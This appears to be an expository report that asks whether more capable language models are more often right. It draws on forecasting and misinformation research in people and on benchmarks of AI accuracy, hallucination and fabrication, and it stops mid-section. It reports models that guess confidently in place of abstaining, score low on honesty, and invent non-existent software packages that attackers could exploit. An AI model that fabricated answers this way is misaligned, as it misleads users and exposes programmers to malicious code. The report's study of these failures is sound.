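# Whether more capable AI systems are more often right, and how inductive bias and training data limit them

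## What it means for a capable system to be right

People have long asked whether greater intelligence brings truer beliefs, and the question now has practical importance for anyone who relies on artificial intelligence (AI). Each generation of AI systems performs better across a wide range of tasks, but this does not guarantee that the newer systems are more often right about the world. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in text.

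A language model depends on the text it learns from, including any errors, and on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the rule "double the last number", which gives 16 next, but they also fit the formula n² − n + 2, which gives 14. The three numbers fit both rules equally well, so a learner that answers 16 is relying on a preference that didn't come from them. A mathematical proof shows that no learner can generalise without such a preference.

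### Deference to AI answers

Many people now get information from these systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. It also found that 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

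Experiments are better evidence of deference than use alone, since a person can read an answer and doubt it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's decision as one's own without noticing. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person delegates one sum but still controls the reasoning. Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice.

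The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Without AI, people answered 27% of the questions correctly, and their willingness to admit ignorance was 44%. With the model's advice, these figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for good answers raised them only to 16% and 8%. The result suggests that many people fail to notice when AI advice is wrong, but it doesn't measure how reliable such advice normally is, because the researchers chose a bad model. Neither experiment tracked a change over time, so the claim that people increasingly defer to AI rests mainly on the growth in its use.

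### Two expectations

Some writers hold that people should adopt a superintelligence's judgement wherever they can, because it would probably be right more often than they are. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this the *principle of epistemic deference* and cites *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The reasoning behind this expectation is that a false belief sooner or later produces a false prediction. An intelligent system notices the failure, traces it to the belief responsible and revises that belief. A more intelligent system does this faster and catches subtler failures. Finding mistakes, including one's own, is part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system should therefore arrive at the truth from almost any starting point.

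Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, reported that Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, had announced a plan for its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and remove errors. xAI would then retrain Grok on the corrected version, because Musk thought models learned from too much "garbage". But Grok would be correcting the corpus with beliefs it had largely acquired from that corpus. It could find an error that conflicts with the rest of the material, such as a date that fifty other documents contradict or a column of figures that does not add up, but an error repeated consistently across all the sources would create no conflict for it to detect.

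The opposing expectation rests on the premise that a system's conclusions depend on its starting assumptions and its data, and that intelligence cannot make up for what both lack. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone with three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could deduce the third sibling's sex from that statement, and the best available answer is 50-50. Family photographs might reveal it, but only by supplying more data.

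Even the 50-50 answer rests on the assumptions that the sexes are about equally common and that one sibling's sex does not help predict another's. Few people notice these assumptions because most people share them and they are nearly correct. When a starting assumption is wrong and the data do not contradict it, a more powerful reasoner will reach the wrong conclusion more efficiently.

The two expectations are closer than they look, since under both, a capable system can correct a belief when evidence bears on it. They differ on how much of what matters can be corrected this way, and on whether a system that learns mostly from human writing gets the right kind of evidence.

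### An exchange about "true beliefs"

LessWrong contributors touched on the same disagreement in a discussion titled *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, started by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's principle that intelligence and motivation are essentially unrelated, so a superintelligence could have nearly any goal. Armstrong was collecting arguments about it and complained that people stop thinking about the problem once they assume a smart AI will work out the right thing to do.

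One reply illustrated the complaint with a two-line dialogue. One speaker asks what goals an AI should have, and the other answers that it need only improve itself, because once it is smart it can figure out the right goals. A commenter called Eugine_Nier then replaced "goals" with "beliefs", so that the answer became "once it's smart it can figure out the true beliefs", and asked how the second version differed from the first.

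Eugine_Nier offered that sentence, spoken by an imagined speaker, as a parallel rather than a prediction. The point was to ask why, if the answer is an evasion when the subject is goals, it would be acceptable when the subject is beliefs. Elsewhere in the discussion, another commenter quoted a question once put to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Eugine_Nier replied that people on the forum nonetheless seemed to expect an AI to form an accurate model of the world from inaccurate input.

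In response to the parallel, JGWeissman agreed that the two cases were not very different, and contrasted both with an AI that acquires accurate beliefs because its designers built in a well-understood method for forming beliefs from observations. Manfred argued that designers who never work out where goals come from get a dangerous AI, while those who never work out where beliefs come from get a harmless program with good intentions. Armstrong replied that people investigate factual and moral beliefs by very different methods. Defending the optimistic view, komponisto argued that "smart" already implies knowing the true beliefs but not having the right goals.

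Komponisto's answer is true only by definition. If a system must have true beliefs to count as smart, we still have to find out whether one that writes excellent code and passes hard examinations is smart in that sense. Manfred's answer assumes that a system with false beliefs would be too ineffective to do harm. This is doubtful for a system that is competent enough to be trusted but wrong on some subjects.

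Being right about facts means having beliefs that match the world. This is separate from having good goals, which means trying to bring about the right things. A system could predict exactly what a poison will do and still aim to use it, or it could aim only to heal and get the dose wrong.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, most of it from the web. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for that piece gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to reduce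 the error, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The error is low when the model's predictions match the text well. Suppose that 70% of the documents that complete a certain sentence name the right city, that 30% name a wrong one, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which will follow. A model that gives the right city a probability of 0.7 then has an average error of 0.61, while a model that gives it 0.99 has an average error of 1.39, more than twice as high.

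Prediction can reward more than imitation. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* considers the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without finding the law that governs its motion. A model that had to predict the next position in his notebook would do better if it discovered the law. Training would then favour knowing more than Brahe knew, because his records depended on where Mars actually was. The page treats as a separate question whether present methods and data are enough for models to get that far. The model would still be predicting what Brahe wrote rather than where Mars was, so if his instrument had always read slightly too high, the best predictor of his notebook would have included that error.

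Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train it to answer questions well. They train it on examples of good replies. They also collect ratings from people or other AI systems, and adjust the model towards the kinds of answers that are rated highly. Finally, they reward it for succeeding at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. These methods differ in how reliably they favour correct answers. Raters can only reward answers that seem right to them, whereas tests check what a program does, although the tests can be badly written.

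### Capability and belief

Capability is how well a system performs across many tasks, and in AI it is the working stand-in for intelligence. Researchers usually measure it with a set of tests. For example, the index that the company Artificial Analysis used in 2025 combined ten tests covering science questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. A model with fewer parameters can be more capable than a larger one.

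In this report, a model's beliefs are the things it asserts and relies on consistently across wordings and contexts. The term makes no claim about inner experience. The definition requires consistency because a model may change its answer when a question is reworded, or give up a correct answer when the user objects.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned this requirement into a measurement in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to sort statements into true, false and neither, and counted these results as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. For each statement P that a model believed, they estimated the probability of P given each other statement that the model did not disbelieve. The stability of P is the share of cases in which this probability stays above the model's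 threshold for belief. In their example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris, but this can't be seen from the probability of the Oslo statement alone.

Across twelve models, the probability of a statement taken alone typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability. Beliefs about where cities are were the most stable, with a median score of 0.88, against 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. When the researchers challenged the models repeatedly in conversation, the less stable beliefs shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, even when the beliefs compared had started with the same probability. A high stability score doesn't show that a belief is true, because a false belief that fits well with all the model's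 other beliefs would also score high.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A test of factual knowledge has more possible outcomes than right and wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions to language models without access to search and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. They sorted the responses into correct answers, partly correct answers, wrong answers, and abstentions, in which the model declined to answer or said that it did not know. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer was 24.8, and they counted "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply that the model was not certain as an abstention.

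Such a count yields several measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partly right or abstentions. It estimates how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. Jackson and colleagues also subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and scale the result to run from −100 to 100. These measures can diverge widely, as they do for two imaginary models that each face 100 questions.

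| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 36 | 11 |
| Abstained | 4 | 44 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 36 of 40 = 90% | 11 of 55 = 20% |
| Right minus wrong | 24 | 34 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 62.5% | 80% |

Model A is right more often when all questions are counted, but model B is right more often when only the questions each model answers are counted. "More often right" therefore has several meanings, and the rankings of real models also change with the measure used.

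No measure is safe to use alone. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was a false answer. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and scores zero on right answers minus wrong answers. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict the next toss. Calibration is useful because it helps a system or its user judge when an answer is worth giving.

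Models A and B could have the same knowledge. If B guessed on 40 of the 44 questions it had declined, and got 15 right and 25 wrong, its results would be identical to A's. Each guess would have a 37.5% chance of being right. Whether B should guess depends on how bad an error is. Guessing helps on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.6 of the credit for a right one. B should therefore always guess in a quiz with no deductions, but a doctor asking about a dose would be better off if B declined to answer.

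## Whether more intelligent people hold truer beliefs

Psychologists can measure people's intelligence separately from the truth of what they believe, so they can check whether the two go together. They usually do this with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. More intelligent people make somewhat more accurate forecasts, but the results are more mixed on questions where people have a side to defend.

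### Forecasting world events

Forecasts make a good test because they can be checked against what happens. In 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence services began a tournament for university teams to predict political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 members of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, who forecast the answers to 199 questions over two years.

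They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave a 75% chance to an event that then happened would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53.

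The table gives the correlation of several factors with accuracy, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions each person chose.

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness towards opposing evidence | 0.10 |

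A correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen forecasters would be the more accurate one about 57% of the time.

The figure is probably higher in the general population, where intelligence varies more than it did among the forecasters. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, a test of visual pattern puzzles. A sample of first-year university students had averaged 7.07 on the same test.

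The figure for updating may partly reflect later information, because someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline has seen news that someone who answered only once has not. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the link with intelligence remained strong. The effects of teams and training are easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments.

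Practice seems to have narrowed the gap between more and less able forecasters. The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. The forecasters saw their accuracy scores every time a question closed, so they had many chances to learn from mistakes.

### Telling true news from false

Research on false news mostly uses the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. One question in an extended version states that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and asks whether it follows that roses are flowers. It doesn't, even though roses are flowers. The test measures the habit of checking a first answer as well as the ability to find a better one, so it is only a partial measure of intelligence. Among the Good Judgment forecasters, scores on the original version correlated at 0.38 with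 scores on Raven's matrices.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. Almost all the experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines, and participants were right about 68% of the time. The researchers measured the ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false", since someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones without being able to tell the difference.

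People who did better on the reflection test were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The estimated effect was 0.66, on a scale where the average ability was 1.19. The estimated effect of education was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news mainly because they do not stop to think, and less because they want it to be true. Two findings support this. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that more analytic people are less likely to believe false news even when it fits their views. The experiment in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that hurrying made people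 worse at telling true from false.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% said the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% of them said Germany should ban it. This myside bias was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it. In another study, the researchers found myside bias on 15 policy positions,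 and it was not smaller among the more able students on any of them.

Intelligence does help when the task tells people to set their beliefs aside. For example, people might be told to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then asked whether it follows logically that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, though the conclusion is false. More intelligent people do better on such problems, but only because the instructions warn them to ignore what they know. The students who judged the cars had no such warning, and each saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask how they would have judged the other. Intelligence seems to help people set a belief aside once they know they should, but it doesn't seem to make them much more likely to notice when they should.

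These samples consisted mostly of university students, who vary less in intelligence than the public. That could hide a weak relation, although several of the correlations were zero. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that anchoring (being pulled towards a number one has just seen) and framing (answering differently when the same choice is worded differently) are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. People have no side to defend in most of these tasks, so a personal stake cannot fully explain the results.

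### The motivated numeracy experiment

Intelligence might even make myside bias worse, because clever people can find better reasons for what they already think. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) report the best-known evidence for this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested 1,111 US adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and asked about their politics. They then gave each person a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the results showed.

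For some participants the study was about a skin cream and whether it made rashes better or worse. For others it was about whether banning concealed handguns in cities had reduced crime or increased it. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the handgun problem with these numbers:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
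| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban, or 75%, and in 107 of 128 cities without one, or 84%, so crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. Two shortcuts lead to the wrong conclusion that a ban increases crime. One is to compare the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose with the 75 where it fell, and the other is to compare the 223 with the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose. The researchers could make the same numbers support the opposite conclusion by swapping the column headings. This gave them four versions, two about the cream and two about the ban, and they showed each participant only one.

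Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, more numerate participants did better regardless of their politics, and 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about a handgun ban, only 57% of that group did.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered seven. Among the less numerate, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics opposed it. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points. The 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points.

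The researchers suggested that numerate people stopped at the shortcut when it gave an answer they liked, and did the harder calculation when it didn't. They also suggested that reading the evidence this way can make sense for the individual, even if it is bad for the country. One person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with friends about it can make them trust that person less.

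### The replications

Most later attempts have not reproduced this result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among ten earlier tests by other researchers. The classification is not always clear-cut. They counted *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) as a failure. That paper reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect in 746 Western Europeans, but found no sign that the effect made more numerate people more polarised.

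Kahan and Peters argued that failed replications might be due to small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, after one of the original authors agreed that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

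People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so their politics did bias them. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the bias was if anything smaller among more numerate people, though that difference could have arisen by chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original study's, and that result was also statistically uncertain.

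Evidence from news headlines gives the original idea a little more support. Sultan and colleagues found that people tended to call a headline true when it suited their politics, and that this tendency was somewhat stronger among those who did well on the reflection test. They advised caution because the effect was small, and noted that studies with large, representative samples had not found it. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), more numerate people judged two invented studies more even-handedly, but the results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that matched their attitudes.

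### Defending a belief and being wrong

There are two claims here that are easy to confuse. One is that intelligence gives no protection against bias, and the other is that clever people are better at defending what they already believe, so that they end up more biased. Neither means that clever people are more often wrong, as these invented figures show:

| | Right when the answer suits them | Right when it doesn't | Gap | Average |
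|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able people | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 45% |
| More able, equally biased | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 65% |
| More able, more biased | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 62.5% |

The results of Stagnaro and colleagues resemble the middle row, and those of Kahan and colleagues resemble the bottom one. In Kahan's model, high numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 points for conservatives and 32 points for liberals when the answer suited them. When it did not, the gains were only 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Numeracy did not make either group less accurate, even though this is the experiment most often cited against clever people. It widened the gap between conservatives and liberals because it helped each group more when the answer suited that group.

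The claim that intelligence gives no protection against bias therefore has good support, especially when people aren't told to set their own views aside. The claim that intelligence makes people more biased rests on one experiment whose result larger studies have mostly failed to replicate, plus a small effect in the headline data. It may still be true in settings these experiments don't capture. Stanovich, West and Toplak cite research in which more intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but the number against their own position rose much less. Having more arguments for a false belief could make a person harder to talk out of it. Kahan and colleagues also point to surveys in which the people who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. These surveys can't show that reasoning caused the division, because people who follow these subjects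 closely may also know better what their own side thinks.

### Stakes, feedback and language models

Together, the studies suggest that intelligence improves accuracy most when people have no stake in the answer and quickly find out whether they were right. The evidence about stakes is more direct than the evidence about feedback. People read the same numbers less accurately when the correct answer went against their politics, and intelligence did little to reduce that effect.

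The evidence about feedback is weaker, because none of these studies varied how quickly people learned the results to see whether that changed the effect of intelligence. The Good Judgment forecasters saw their scores regularly and did much better than chance. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, professionals predicted political events up to five years ahead and often struggled to beat simple statistical models. Feedback may help everyone rather than mainly the most intelligent, which would fit the decline in the Raven's correlation during the tournament.

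These results may not carry over to language models. The social motive that Kahan and colleagues describe does not apply directly, because a model does not risk losing friends if it changes its position on gun control, although post-training can reward it for agreeing with its user. People also check many of their beliefs through direct experience, and soon find out if they are wrong about whether a pan is hot or a shop is open, whereas a model in pretraining learns about such things from what people have written.

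## How accuracy and false answers change as AI models improve

More capable language models usually answer more questions correctly, but they don't always give fewer false answers. A model that doesn't know the answer can decline to answer, but some very capable models rarely do.

### Early tests on which larger models did worse

Because language models learn from human writing, a better model might reproduce human mistakes more faithfully. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Larger models tended to repeat more falsehoods than smaller ones, which *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) attributes to imitation of those misconceptions.

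In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that larger models, and models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Accuracy can rise at the same time, because a model that answers questions it would once have avoided will get some right and others wrong.

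Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested more than 30 models in Dutch to help the City of Amsterdam choose among them. The study's factuality score averages three translated tests, including a short version of TruthfulQA. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 0.76, while several small models fell into the lowest of five bands. The strongest recent models therefore did better on the three tests together, but the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from TruthfulQA.

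The researchers also tested the models on 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because the question rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information. Various language models generated these prompts from examples, and the researchers checked, filtered and corrected them. A model's honesty score was the share of these prompts on which it acknowledged the problem. GPT-5 had the lowest score, at 0.14, while its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.43. Two recent models from the French company Mistral also scored high on factuality (0.71 and 0.75) and low on honesty (0.21 each).

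Samson and colleagues concluded that the most capable models seem to gain factuality but lose honesty. That conclusion rests on a few models, and across the whole group, models with higher factuality scores tended to have slightly higher honesty scores. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum, so GPT-5 may behave differently in normal use. Still, the results show that a model can have the highest score on one measure and the lowest on the other.

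### Accuracy and hallucination in 2025

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience, the 6,000-question test described earlier, to count abstentions separately from errors. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The system also removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. The researchers used a Google model to grade the answers because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did.

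Their main score is

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. An equivalent formula shows how accuracy and the hallucination rate combine. If a model's accuracy is A% and its hallucination rate is h, written as a fraction, it gives wrong answers to h × (100 − A)% of all the questions. Its net score is therefore

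net score = A − h × (100 − A)

The table applies this to five models from 2025. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released just after the test appeared, come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
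| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong. Greater knowledge can therefore reduce the number of false answers even if a model is no more likely to decline to answer when it lacks the correct answer. Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers but also the fewest correct ones.

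Jackson and colleagues then compared the results with model size, which they could do only for models with published parameter counts. Larger models were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than much larger ones.

The researchers found a similar mismatch between net scores and general capability, which they measured with the Artificial Analysis index of ten tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but had poor net scores because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks lower on general tasks, had one of the better net scores. It seems that a larger model can hold more facts, but how it behaves when it lacks one depends on other things, including how post-training rewards guessing.

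### The leading models in November 2026

On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure in the newer edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54.

The formula shows how this happened. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply an accuracy of about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon was not in the top three by net score, and the third-best score was 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. The table gives these estimates.

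| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% at most | 2–4% | 50% at least | 4% |

Which of the three is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer cancelled only about half a right answer, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would be roughly level, and with an even smaller penalty Fable would lead. Argon would overtake Carbon only if a wrong answer cancelled at least about four right answers.

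The best scores have improved a great deal since the test appeared in November 2025, when the highest accuracy was 39%, the highest net score was 4.8 and the lowest hallucination rate was 26%. The improvement is probably larger than the change in scores, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Any training on the tenth of the questions that is public doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

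Progress is uneven, however. Claude Fable 5.1 is right far more often than Grok 4 was a year earlier, but its hallucination rate is similar, at 69% compared with 64%. The order of the leading models may also have changed since 1 November. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has released Astra 6.2 and that Google's Gemini Neon has had very positive feedback.

### Questions about things that don't exist

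Researchers can also measure false answers by asking about something invented, since the right response is to say that it doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that a model could not fulfil as written and gave them to 17 models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as a request for a program to count the distinct items in a data stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there were. Others referred to plausible software that nobody had published, such as a package (a piece of ready-made code) called dotenv-vault-lite. The table gives the fabrication rate, the share of requests that a model answered with code or claims that had no basis in fact.

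| Parameters | Theoretically impossible requests | Plausible things that don't exist | Non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising invented software. One likely reason is that textbooks and web pages explain why certain tasks are impossible, but very few pages state that a particular package doesn't exist. The model has to infer this from the name's absence from its training data, which is hard because many real packages appear there only a few times.

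Models fabricated answers less often when a request looked odd. They did so for 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but for 94% of those that named a non-existent JavaScript package. They also fabricated more often when the request sounded like routine work than when it sounded like a question from a learner (64% against 43%). These failures can be dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under a package name that models often invent and wait for programmers to install it.

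Dasu and colleagues used another language model to judge the responses, and it agreed with human labels in 94% of the 138 cases they checked. They also included 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled. The models wrongly refused in only one of their 1,547 responses to these, so the better models were not just refusing more requests of every kind.

The size pattern had exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, fabricated an answer to every request for a non-existent JavaScript or Rust package. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did so for only half of those requests, and for 31% of all the plausible but non-existent things. However, it gave no answer to 28 of the 361 prompts because it used its entire output limit on reasoning.

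Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, found that fabrication can also rise with model size. They invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read. They then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when and where it began or happened.

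The researchers tested models of different sizes from two families. The table averages the results over the four question types and over both terms and names.

| Family | Parameters | Average fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 13% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 9% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 7% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8% |
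| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 22% |

In the Qwen family, the fabrication rate fell steadily up to 14 billion parameters, then more than doubled at 32 billion. The larger Llama model also fabricated more often than the smaller one. The increase was greatest when a question assumed that an invented event or work was real. On questions about where the invented event or work came from, Qwen's fabrication rate rose from 16% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, while on questions that directly asked whether it existed, the rate rose only from about 3% to 6%.

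These results don't show that larger models are worse at telling real things from invented ones. The small Llama model, which rarely fabricated, was also among the models that more often declined to answer about real things, so the larger Llama model may be less cautious in general. The evidence for a rise in fabrication is also limited to one step up in size in each family, and the larger models in the code study did better.

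Invented names are still a useful test because models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts, compared with 0.322 for common concepts.

### Errors that build up in long answers

Tests with short answers miss errors that lead to further errors. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and bases each new piece on what it has already written. A wrong birthplace at the start of a biography can therefore lead to a wrong school a few sentences later. Chakrabarti studied this in three families of models by asking for long answers and checking each factual claim. The table shows how often claims in short biographies written by Qwen 3 models were false.

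| Parameters | False claims at the start | Increase by the end | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.4% | 2.7 points | 3% |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 24.3 points | 43% |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 15.2 points | 70% |
| 32 billion | 20.3% | 22.3 points | 110% |

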